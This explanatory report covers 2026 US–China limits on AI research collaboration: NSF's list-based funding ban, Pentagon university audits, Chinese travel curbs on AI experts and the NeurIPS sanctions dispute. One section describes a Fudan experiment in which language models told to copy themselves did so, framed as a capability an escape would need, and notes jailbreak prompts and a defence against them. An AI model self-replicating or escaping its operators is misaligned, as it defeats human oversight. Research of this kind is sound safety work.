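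Reports differ on how many lists the NSF plan uses. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 in the letter's appendix. Some accounts say seven, probably because the lists come from seven departments and agencies. The compliance office at the University of California, San Francisco names these as the Departments of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security, the Federal Communications Commission, and Customs and Border Protection. NSF would apply the same ban to all 12 lists, whatever their original legal force.

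*Science* magazine reported that the plan would end NSF-funded work with nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. That may be close to true for engineering schools with defence ties, but it is misleading for AI, because Peking, Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities, all important in AI research, were still not on the lists when NSF published its letter.

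The ban had not taken effect by 4 December 2026, when *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) still described it as a proposal. Several news reports had given 1 October as the starting date, but NSF had promised only to begin in fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027, once its new grant rules were ready. In a presentation on those rules, NSF gave its target as early to mid fiscal year 2027.

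Accounts also conflict on whether Congress has frozen NSF's plan. In May, the White House budget office proposed a wider rule that would bar all federal grants from paying for research with partners in "countries of concern", including China. Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming* explains that a stopgap spending law of 2 September blocks that proposal, and any substantially similar one, until 11 December. Education Week's *The Future of Education Research* (2026) treats NSF's rules as blocked too. But an earlier Education Week article, Lieberman's *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December* (2026), reported that other agencies could continue with their own changes.

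After receiving more than 3,000 comments, NSF published a second draft on 28 October and took comments until 27 November. The new draft removed wording that would have brought NSF's rules into line with the budget office's proposal, according to FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies. It keeps the ban but ties it to specific lists. It also protects researchers' participation in international conferences and exchanges where scientific information flows openly in both directions.

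Other agencies restrict joint work in different ways. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires advance approval for any "foreign component" of a grant, which includes foreign collaborations that researchers expect to produce a joint paper. United Daily News reports that NIH has also barred scientists in China and five other countries from 21 biomedical databases and stopped related projects with partners there. The Wolf Amendment already limits NASA's bilateral research with China. These rules affect AI mainly where it overlaps with medicine or space, while NSF is one of the main public funders of university computer science.

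### An interpretability researcher with a co-author in Shanghai

Suppose an American computer scientist has an NSF grant for interpretability, which means explaining an AI model's behaviour from what happens inside it. She has published with a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the two now want to test a method for detecting deception in language models.

In early December 2026, NSF's planned ban does not yet stop them. Shanghai Jiao Tong has been on the Section 1286 list since July, so that ban would already apply if she were using a Pentagon grant awarded for this joint work.

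Once NSF's ban takes effect, she would have to check the 12 lists before submitting a new proposal. In early July, she would have found her co-author's university on none of them. After the Pentagon's update, she would find it listed, even though neither NSF's rule nor the two scientists' research had changed.

The researcher and an authorised official at her university would each have to certify that they complied with the ban. The university would be responsible for finding and stopping any prohibited activity before it spent NSF money. The law firm Steptoe (2026) warns that a false certification could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which covers recklessness as well as deliberate lies.

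The July letter and the October draft give these answers for her main options:

| What she might do | Position under NSF's planned ban |
|---|---|
| Run the joint tests on her NSF grant | Banned |
| Accept a post or research support from Shanghai Jiao Tong during the grant | Banned, even for unrelated work |
| Read, cite or independently repeat her co-author's published work | Lawful |
| Discuss results at an international conference with open exchange | Protected in the October draft |
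| Write a separate paper with him, using no NSF money | Not banned by the letter |
| Finish a joint paper that began under an existing grant | Unclear |

Keeping the separate paper separate would be difficult. A doctoral student paid from the NSF grant could not work on the paper during those paid hours, and the team would have to avoid computers bought with the grant. Steptoe notes that NSF had not defined "research collaboration" and advises universities to examine joint publications, visiting scholars and shared data, and to take more control of grant applications away from individual professors. Given that advice, a cautious researcher might stop coauthoring papers with a colleague in Shanghai.

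If a researcher's co-author moved from a listed institution to Peking University, and that university stayed off the lists, the two could again use an NSF grant for their joint work. The ban also wouldn't cover a drone-guidance project with a professor already at Peking, although export controls might. The ban is easy to administer because officials need only check the collaborator's employer, but this also makes it a poor way to separate protective AI research from dangerous research.

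### The audits of 30 universities

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 American universities to audit their ties with listed institutions and report back within two weeks. It also asked about groups linked to "rebranded" Confucius Institutes, Chinese government-backed language and culture programmes. Universities had to assess any exposure of sensitive research and end "problematic" partnerships, or risk losing future funding.

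The Pentagon announced the results on 19 October in a statement that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. It reported more than 80 "termination-related actions" and said all 30 universities had dealt with the relationships it had identified. Some of the actions were precautionary and involved institutions that were not on the list.

Neither the Pentagon nor the main news reports said how many of the actions involved unlisted institutions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026). The total is therefore a poor measure of how many banned partnerships the audits uncovered. The precautionary cases are better evidence that universities cut more partnerships than the law requires when their funding is at risk, though without a breakdown nobody can tell how common that was.

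The few cases with public details also suggest that some of the 80 actions only sped up an existing decision or concerned work that had already ended. Virginia Tech will end a joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University after the current academic year, but it had already decided in 2025 to wind the programme down by 2029 and had stopped admitting students. The Pentagon had also flagged its links with Shandong University. The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* reports Virginia Tech's reply that active work with Shandong had ended in 2019 and that recent joint papers came from earlier research. Auditors who rely on publication dates can easily mistake old work for a current partnership.

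Southern Illinois University Carbondale is a clearer example of government pressure. A Pentagon official asked it to review its ties with nine Chinese entities, and the university at first saw no need to cut any. It later ended an agreement with Shenyang Aerospace University because the Pentagon insisted. Drake University in Iowa said the government had raised concerns about its joint degree programme with Qingdao University, which is not on the list.

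No AI safety project is publicly known to have ended because of the audits or the funding bans. This is only weak evidence that none has, because most of the 80 actions remain secret. Audits also would not show projects that researchers gave up before applying for funding.

Global Times' *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China* cites unnamed scholars at Chinese universities that had been on other American lists for years. They said their joint research with American institutions had dwindled and largely stopped. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and opposes the bans, so their account needs independent support. If it is accurate, NSF's ban would change less at those universities than at Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, where the restrictions are new.

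### AI safety research at the listed universities

Listed universities have produced safety research that American scientists might want to repeat or extend. The best known is a Fudan study from December 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, by Pan and three colleagues. They connected two freely available language models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to software that let each run commands on a computer, and told each model to copy itself. In ten trials each, Meta's model produced a separate working copy five times and Alibaba's nine times.

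The researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them access to the files they needed, so the result does not mean that a model would try to escape or could break out of a company's protected systems. The study is still useful because it tested one capability an escape would require. An American group could work alone on the harder question of whether a model can obtain its own files from a secure system, but working with the Fudan team would let the two groups compare their software and check whether they count the same thing as a success.

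Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers created R-Judge, which uses records of AI agents at work to test whether language models notice when an agent is doing something risky. A researcher at the University of Science and Technology of China, which is also on the Section 1286 list, helped develop a defence against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. The method surrounds each request with a reminder to answer responsibly. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the team reported that this cut the success rate of jailbreaks against ChatGPT from about 67% to 19%.

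Anyone can still read these papers and try the methods, which may be enough for a simple defence such as a reminder. But nobody has measured how much AI safety research depends on closer contact with the listed universities.

The lists can also be unclear about who they cover. The Chinese Academy of Sciences appears on the Section 1286 list with "select affiliates", including its Institute of Computing Technology. The list does not name the academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing, where Zeng Yi, a prominent Chinese researcher on AI safety and ethics, has worked. An American partner could reasonably ask whether the listing covers all of the academy's staff. Most university compliance offices would probably assume it does until the Pentagon told them otherwise.

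### The security case for a ban

Supporters of the bans argue that the United States should not help pay for research at institutions that serve a rival's military. China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it harder to separate a university's civilian work from its defence work. Listed universities such as Beihang and Harbin Institute of Technology have long-standing ties to the defence industry. Xidian University houses two defence laboratories, one for radar signal processing and one for antennas, which the Pentagon also lists individually.

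In its September 2025 report *Fox in the Henhouse*, the House Select Committee on China identified more than 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations connected to China's defence research and industry. The full value of the awards that supported the papers was more than $2.5 billion, but this figure does not show how much money or knowledge reached China.

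The committee's findings are strong evidence that case-by-case review was not working as intended. Pentagon officials were supposed to consider foreign ties, yet the department kept funding a large amount of research with institutions linked to the Chinese military. An official reviewing a proposal may not know what a Chinese partner does for its defence ministry, and the partner may be unable or unwilling to say. A list lets the government use intelligence that it cannot share with each university.

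The committee has also ended partnerships without any ban. United Daily News reports that the committee had examined nine joint US–Chinese institutes, and eight closed after it took an interest in them. The eight included one in Shenzhen that the University of California, Berkeley, ran with Tsinghua. A closure in response to political attention does not establish that an institute had leaked anything, though supporters would consider the closures a success.

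Courts have found clear wrongdoing in some cases, but the conduct does not closely match what the new bans prohibit. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of illegally exporting data from an Air Force project on controlling drones with plasma. He had given a Chinese graduate student access to the data and taken some of it to China. The work was under export controls, so it was not fundamental research, and existing law was enough to convict him.

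The main proven case of espionage in AI took place at a company. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. He had secretly copied files while pursuing business interests in China. A ban on university grants for joint research would not have prevented the theft.

Supporters reasonably reply that a shortage of convictions is not evidence that the collaboration did no harm, since openly published joint research was lawful and prosecutors can only charge people with breaking the law. They worry that American scientists may help a Chinese military laboratory through ordinary cooperation, for example by teaching its researchers how to solve a problem more quickly. The committee's count of papers shows that such contact happened, but not what military value it had.

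Failure to disclose foreign ties is a separate concern. In August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million over civil allegations that it had not disclosed employees' ties to Chinese institutions on NASA and NSF projects. Severi's *$900 Million From Adversary Nations Flowed Into US Colleges* reports that in November the State and Education Departments told universities they had accepted more than $900 million in a year from countries of concern, out of over $9 billion in foreign gifts and contracts. These figures are a reason to improve reporting, since an agency cannot assess a risk it does not know about, but they do not distinguish a donation for a language course from a contract for research with military uses.

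### What universities say about breadth and duplication

The American Council on Education, a university association, objected that the Pentagon's announcement of the audits implied wrongdoing without offering evidence. The published Section 1286 list has the same weakness because it gives each institution's name, aliases and country, but not the reason for listing it. A university cannot tell whether the Pentagon suspects Fudan of stealing technology or working for the military, or merely considers it a risk.

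The Pentagon sometimes lists a single laboratory. It names a defence laboratory for intelligent information processing at Shenzhen University, but not the university itself. If it had done the same at Fudan or Shanghai Jiao Tong, scientists elsewhere on campus would have been free to work with Americans. Defenders of a university-wide listing can argue that people and equipment move easily between departments and that a military laboratory could publish under another name. That is a real problem, but it would be easier to judge if the government published even a short reason for each listing.

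Universities also argue that they already follow many overlapping rules. The university association AAU points to Section 226 of the 2025 defence act, which separately requires the Pentagon to check its research awards periodically. Other agencies also require researchers to disclose foreign jobs and support. NSF replies that adopting the Pentagon's approach will simplify the system. That is plausible for a university that already checks all the lists, but a smaller college without Pentagon grants would face new work.

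Scientific groups have had some success in narrowing NSF's plan. FASEB thanked the agency for using named lists and protecting conferences. Among its remaining concerns, it put the rules for cancelling grants ahead of the China ban. McKenzie reports that other research organisations still warn that the restrictions could complicate compliance and discourage work that benefits the United States.

Chinese critics object to the policy as a whole. Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026) treats it as a threat to science, and the Chinese embassy has accused Washington of defining national security too broadly. But China restricts its own scientists' contacts and data, which weakens its argument that only the United States is limiting collaboration.

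### Canada's two tests and the European Union's advice

Canada has had a list-based rule since May 2024, but it does not refuse a grant because of an institution's name alone. Under its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, the federal funding agencies reject an application only if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Does the research aim to advance a technology on the government's list of sensitive areas?
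- Does anyone working on the grant belong to, or receive support from, an institution on a second list?

Canada's list of institutions began with about 100 in China, Russia and Iran. Its list of sensitive technologies includes machine learning, so it could cover much AI safety research, especially work that builds new methods, though it might not cover a study of how people respond to chatbots. Canada could protect some joint safety work by excluding certain kinds of testing from the technology list, without removing any institution from the other list.

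The European Union's approach is more flexible. In May 2024 its member governments adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security that does not single out any country. Under the recommendation, universities should consider the partner, the partner's country, the field of research and their own vulnerabilities together. A European university could therefore approve a project with Shanghai Jiao Tong on interpretability and refuse one on recognising military targets.

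This flexibility requires people who can make those decisions well. A small university may know little about a Chinese partner's military links, and two universities might reach opposite conclusions about the same laboratory. The recommendation therefore encourages governments to provide advice and share information.

Under American law, the Pentagon could waive its ban to fund a joint test for dangerous AI behaviour if the responsible official decided that the project served national security. NSF's July letter mentions no waiver, so a similar project on an NSF grant could require a change to the rule.

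## China's limits on travel by its AI experts

A joint project that met every American funding rule could still stall if the Chinese partner could not get permission to travel. In early 2025 the Chinese government was advising leading AI experts not to visit the United States. By 2026 it was requiring some of them to seek approval before any trip abroad. The government has published little about these limits, which are known mainly from anonymous sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, The Information, the Financial Times and Bloomberg.

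### From advice to approval

On 28 February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. A summary of the report in Taipei Times (2025) said officials were also discouraging executives in AI and robotics from visiting American allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Those who travelled had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. There was no official ban, but GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province.

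DeepSeek, whose parent company is in Zhejiang, startled the industry in January 2025 with its cheap and capable models. That March, three people familiar with DeepSeek told The Information, an American technology news site, that its executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. Employees working on the models had to hand in their passports, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. The Decoder could not establish whether the company or the government was behind the order. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees, so a ban on even a few dozen would have covered a large part of one of China's best laboratories.

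A year later the authorities took a stronger measure, barring two executives of the start-up Manus from leaving China. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The company had moved from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta announced in December that it was buying it. The price was about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules before imposing the ban, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The two could still travel within the country, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country as it reviews sale* (2026).

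On 27 April the planning agency ordered the companies to undo the sale. In August, *China vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* in Diário de Notícias, citing the Financial Times, reported that China planned to lift the travel ban once the companies had done so. It also reported that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore. Manus announced on 1 September that it was operating independently again, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in Global Times.

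The Manus ban was part of an investigation into a company sale and was unrelated to conferences. But both men were based in Singapore, and after being summoned to one meeting they could not leave China for months. Fortune notes that Beijing routinely stops people it may investigate from leaving. A Chinese researcher abroad with ties to a sensitive company now has some reason to hesitate before visiting home.

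In May 2026 Bloomberg reported a much wider system, in which government agencies had told a number of founders, researchers and executives that they needed approval before any trip abroad. The article, which The Straits Times reprinted as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. Some engineers previously had to report their travel plans, but not necessarily wait for permission.

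Bloomberg reported in September that Beijing had extended the approval rule to spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The government had notified several people and planned to add more over time, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the list.

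### What the published law allows

Since 2013, the Exit and Entry Administration Law has let government departments stop citizens from leaving China if their departure might endanger national security or interests. On 31 July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a 19-article regulation that specifies some of the grounds for doing so. It took effect on 15 September.

Under Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the Commerce Ministry and other departments may bar a citizen from leaving China if that person has violated export controls, rules on trade in technology or "other regulations", and the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Bans on the other grounds in Article 4 last between six months and three years, but the clause on technology gives no time limit.

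CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect* described the regulation as barring citizens whom the government considers a potential threat to technology security, without mentioning that a violation is required. China's immigration administration complained about such reports in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), where an unnamed police-university professor also said that Article 4 does not target academic exchanges. The professor has a point about the wording, but "other regulations" is an open category, and officials need only find that harm is possible. They must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, though Article 6 lets them withhold both where national security or a criminal investigation is at stake.

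The regulation does not account for the approval list that Bloomberg described. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, concludes that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval and that the authorities may not stop people from leaving solely because of their job or employer. Bloomberg's sources said officials were choosing people by how important they were to the country, without accusing them of breaking any rule. If both accounts are right, the approvals are based on an unpublished instruction or on the older power to stop departures that might harm national interests.

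Song and Guan also distinguish an employer's controls from a formal exit ban. Public officials who travel without their organisation's approval generally face internal discipline, and border officers can stop them only if a competent authority has imposed a ban. In practice the distinction may not help much, since people whose employers hold their passports cannot travel abroad anyway.

| Control | Whom it affects | What it rests on |
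|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States, with a report before the trip and a debriefing after it | Leading founders, executives and researchers, from 2025 | Unwritten guidance, known from anonymous sources |
| Handing in passports | Some DeepSeek staff, and senior people at state firms | DeepSeek: anonymous sources, author of the order unclear. State firms: long-standing practice |
| Approval before each trip | Selected people at private AI companies, and some of their relatives | No published rule identified, known from anonymous sources |
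| Exit ban | People under investigation, or whose violations may endanger security | Published law |

New export controls may soon widen what counts as a violation. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). They would cover core technology for models trained on "important data" that have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures including performance, usage and safety. The ministry took comments until 15 November. The draft exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain, so a scientist could still present a published safety paper abroad. But sharing unpublished code from a covered model could break the export rules, which could lead to an exit ban under Article 4.

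### Why Beijing restricts travel while recruiting abroad

Chinese officials fear that experts will reveal confidential information about the country's progress, according to the Journal's report. Experts can still reveal such information even though the industry gives away many of its models, because a downloadable model doesn't include its developers' tacit knowledge or their plans for the next version.

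The Chinese government also worries that a foreign country will detain its experts. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States in December 2018 and did not let her go home until September 2021. American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran, while China called the case political. An AI founder whose company faces American sanctions could reasonably see a risk in travelling through Canada. Fear of detention explains advice to avoid the United States and its allies better than it explains a rule that reportedly covers all travel abroad.

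Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that he was not surprised China wanted to stop people leaving, given American salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought China had done a very good job of bringing researchers home, but that their trips back might now be "one way journeys".

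Meanwhile, China is trying to attract foreigners. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which young foreign scientists and engineers can apply for without an invitation from a Chinese employer. It also hosts large AI events. Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate based in Canada who warns that people could lose control of AI.

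The two policies are compatible if Beijing wants to bring knowledge in and keep it from leaving, but each makes the other harder to carry out. Chinese scientists abroad may put off returning if success at home could cost them the freedom to travel. Bloomberg points out that ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to list. Researchers who stay will have fewer chances to persuade foreign colleagues to join them.

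Other countries restrict travel too, as Beijing's defenders can fairly point out. The professor in Global Times noted that the State Department can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad would seriously damage national security. Americans with security clearances also have to report foreign trips in advance. But they accept that condition when they take the clearance, whereas the Chinese government has apparently imposed its approval rule on people who joined private companies without agreeing to such a condition.

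### Who can still attend a meeting

Suppose a group in Singapore holds a workshop on deceptive behaviour in AI models and invites three people from China: an engineer who trains models at DeepSeek, a professor who directs a state laboratory, and a doctoral student.

The engineer may be on the approval list, and the organisers have no way to check. The professor may count as a public official, a category that, according to Song and Guan, includes managers of publicly funded research bodies. The professor may also need the university's permission to travel or have to ask for a passport back. None of the reports mentions restrictions on ordinary students, so the student can probably travel without permission. The workshop could then have a fair number of Chinese participants but nobody who has worked on the most capable Chinese models.

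Chinese guests would not need to apply for an American visa to attend an event in Singapore. Holding it there would also have avoided the main warning of 2025, which concerned the United States and its allies. But the approvals Bloomberg described apply to overseas travel in general, so people on the list now need approval even to visit a neutral country.

The few known cases fit this pattern but don't prove it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The Journal's report did not give his reason, and he rarely appears in public anyway. Another founder of a major AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on Beijing's instructions, so at least some pressure predates the 2025 report. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, did go to Paris and discussed AI risks on a panel with the Canadian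 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, gave a rare public talk in November 2025 at a conference in Wuzhen, in eastern China. In 2026 the clearest absences are those of Xiao and Ji, who could not attend any event abroad while their ban lasted.

Nobody has published a count of Chinese experts who turned down foreign invitations because of these rules. Attendance figures alone would not give this number, because American visa refusals also keep people away and a dispute over NeurIPS led to a Chinese boycott in 2026.

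Chinese experts don't need exit approval to attend a meeting held in China, and company engineers can be included more easily. Many Americans can enter without a visa for up to ten days if they are on their way to a third country. But American scientists have to consider how the trip will look to their funders, and some will worry about their safety. CNA reports that Chinese authorities arrested Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan in June 2026, accusing him of endangering national security. The US government says China is holding him improperly, and China says he is suspected of breaking its laws. His work had nothing to do with AI, but an American university's travel office would still take note of the arrest.

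Under Article 3 of the new regulation, Chinese hosts who issue invitation letters are also responsible for the letters' accuracy and must help the authorities check it. This is a small burden for a large university but might deter a small research group.

### Whether a delegate can speak freely

A scientist who will need permission for the next trip has a strong reason to avoid trouble on the current one. The debriefings described in 2025 add to that pressure, because travellers must report what they discussed as well as where they went. Article 4 of the new regulation also allows a ban of up to three years on citizens who break the law abroad in ways that harm national security or interests. A careful scientist might avoid anything an official could later call a disclosure.

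Song and Guan advise that, before technical staff travel, companies keep written records and set clear limits on what information staff can share. They also ask whether a spoken conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. The same question applies to video calls, so meeting online avoids the need for travel approval but not the risk of disclosing controlled technology.

Such meetings can still be useful. Delegates can discuss published methods and hypothetical accidents fairly safely, and they can listen to anything. Soviet delegates in 1967 spoke under closer supervision, yet the American argument reached people with a say in weapons decisions. When a delegate is debriefed in Beijing, a foreign scientist's warning could likewise reach officials who would not otherwise hear it. Employees of American AI companies are also not free to describe their unreleased models.

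Supervision does the most harm when foreign researchers want to learn about a company's practices. If a DeepSeek engineer will not say how the company tests its models for dangerous behaviour, foreign listeners can't tell whether it has no tests, has good ones it wants to protect, or has told its staff to avoid the subject. Organisers can send questions in advance to give a delegate time to get answers cleared. Those answers would probably be accurate, but they would be unlikely to include any doubts the company's own engineers had about the tests.

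## The NeurIPS sanctions rule of 2026 and what lost conferences cost

Chinese researchers who have permission to travel still need a conference that will accept their submissions. In March 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation, the Californian non-profit that runs the NeurIPS conference, announced a rule that seemed to shut out many of China's largest technology companies. The foundation corrected the rule four days later. By then, several Chinese scientific associations had called for a boycott, and the largest kept its own penalties in place after the correction.

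### From the handbook to the apology

On 23 March, the NeurIPS foundation published the handbook for its December meeting. According to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, the foundation wrote that it was "required by law to comply with US sanctions and trade restrictions" and so could not accept papers from sanctioned institutions. It counted peer review and publication as "services" that it could not provide to people representing those institutions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions.

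According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, the handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers American sanctions. Authors could look up institutions there, and the results included many Chinese technology companies. The Wire China understood the ban to extend to these companies' collaborators. If so, one co-author at Huawei could have kept a paper written mostly at Tsinghua out of the conference.

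On Wednesday 25 March, the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and stop reviewing for it. It also threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended conferences unless NeurIPS corrected the rule. The threat was serious because many Chinese universities use the list when they hire and promote people.

The Chinese Association of Automation announced a similar boycott on Thursday, and the China Society of Image and Graphics also objected. The same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of politicising research (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

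Individual researchers withdrew too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review for NeurIPS in 2026, although she had no tie to a listed institution or a sanctioned country. Two researchers at Tencent and one at the University of Illinois had declined to take on senior roles or to review, though an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page that names them mentions resignations by senior researchers. The Wire China also reported that some Chinese scientists had rejected invitations to help oversee the reviewing.

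On Friday 27 March CAST stopped accepting funding applications to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also said scientists applying to its programmes could not present papers from that year's conference as their representative work. Yicai Global (2026), a Shanghai news service, reported the decision at 11:06 a.m., when it was probably still Thursday evening in California. NeurIPS apologised on X later that Friday, so CAST seems to have acted first.

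The organisers said they had linked to a tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than NeurIPS had to follow, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. They blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, and narrowed the rule to the SDN list. In a statement on its website, NeurIPS said the corrected policy was consistent with its own past practice and with that of ACM and IEEE, two large societies for computing and engineering.

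### Which list the foundation had to follow

Americans may not provide services to anyone on the Treasury's SDN list, and OFAC can fine an organisation even if it breaks this rule by accident. The rule applies to the American foundation abroad, so holding the conference in Sydney made no difference. If peer review is a service, the foundation could break the law by reviewing a paper from an organisation on the list.

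But OFAC's search tool also covers lists with much weaker effects. One names Chinese companies that the US government links to China's military and surveillance industries. Americans may not invest in these companies' shares, but the list does not stop anyone from reviewing their papers. In 2021 the Treasury added Huawei and several well-known Chinese AI companies to the list. An author who looked up Huawei would have found a match and could reasonably have concluded that the company's papers were banned.

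Press accounts often confused the lists. The AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page puts Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and the chipmaker SMIC on the SDN list. If that were right, narrowing the rule to the SDN list would not have readmitted any of them. Yicai Global's short report referred to the "entity list", while Tang, writing for the same outlet, correctly named the Treasury's SDN list. Tang put the number of Chinese entities on it at about 873, but that number doesn't show how many had ever submitted a paper to NeurIPS.

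A check of the organisations against the lists gives this picture:

| Organisation | Main US lists | In OFAC's search tool? | Could submit after the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, SMIC, Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk, DJI | Entity List, Treasury investment list | Yes | Yes |
| China Telecom | Treasury investment list | Yes | Yes |
| Tencent | Section 1260H list | No | Yes |
| Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology | Entity List, Section 1286 list | No | Yes |
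| Skoltech | SDN list | Yes | No |

Researchers at Tencent and the two universities still had reason to worry, because the foundation had mentioned "trade restrictions" as well as sanctions. An author at Beihang could easily have taken that phrase to include the Entity List.

It is also unclear exactly what the first version of the rule covered. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* quotes a clause naming the SDN list and presents that clause as the original text, whereas The Star treats the list as a later clarification. The accounts may differ because the text named the SDN list at some point during the week while the link still led to the wider tool.

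The corrected rule still bars researchers at Skoltech, a Russian university that does a good deal of AI research, from submitting papers on any subject. The Treasury put Skoltech on the SDN list in August 2022. News reports tended to describe the list as one for terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals, which makes the corrected rule seem less important for science than it is.

Even the narrower rule may be stricter than the law requires. Congress has exempted "informational materials" from many sanctions. According to The Transmitter, in 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from countries under American embargoes. IEEE could then review and copy-edit papers from countries such as Iran and Cuba. But that decision concerned embargoed countries rather than organisations on the SDN list, so a foundation that relied on it would be taking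 a legal risk.

Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers should say whether they had asked OFAC for exemptions. The handbook does not mention any such request. Its only line on institutional eligibility, in version V2026.3, refers authors to State Department guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026). The State Department does not run the SDN list, so a Chinese author cannot tell from that line alone which rule applies.

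Some researchers wanted the foundation to move out of the United States. Moving would free the foundation from much of American sanctions law, but its American reviewers would still have to obey that law. A Swiss foundation could accept a submission from Skoltech but struggle to find enough reviewers who were allowed to review it.

There is a case for excluding more companies than the law requires. Peer review gives authors free expert advice, and a NeurIPS paper helps a company recruit. The United States restricted Hikvision and Megvii over the surveillance of Uyghurs in China's Xinjiang region, and a scientist might refuse to help them for that reason alone. But excluding companies on these grounds would be an ethical decision, which the conference should make openly, and it would keep out listed companies' safety research along with their surveillance research.

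The NeurIPS handbook already excludes some papers by subject, refusing research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal (NeurIPS, 2026). That rule would allow a Huawei paper on detecting deception in language models to go to reviewers but exclude a paper on missile guidance from an unlisted university. Reviewers would not always recognise a military purpose, but they can at least see what the research is about.

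### What lasted after the apology

CAST did not withdraw its penalties when NeurIPS corrected the rule. The penalties still let Chinese academic societies judge the merit of a NeurIPS paper for themselves, The Standard reported. CAST is also only one of the bodies that fund and assess Chinese scientists. The China Computer Federation had made its main threat conditional on NeurIPS refusing to correct the rule, so it could drop that threat after the correction.

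The uncertainty may have kept away more papers than the penalties did. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the reviewing in earlier years told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit. They feared that people in China would consider a NeurIPS paper politically incorrect and that it would harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and had different interests. The deadline in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) was 6 May, which gave researchers almost six weeks after the apology to decide.

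Nobody outside the conference can yet tell how many researchers stayed away, because NeurIPS does not appear to have published the number of papers submitted in 2026, or a breakdown of authors by country, before the Sydney meeting opened on 6 December. The nearest official figure is the number of proposals for workshops, the smaller single-topic meetings at the end of the conference. NeurIPS (2026) received 477, a significant increase on the year before, and accepted 102. Demand for places was also high, and NeurIPS worked through waiting lists for Sydney and a second site in Atlanta before it reopened general registration.

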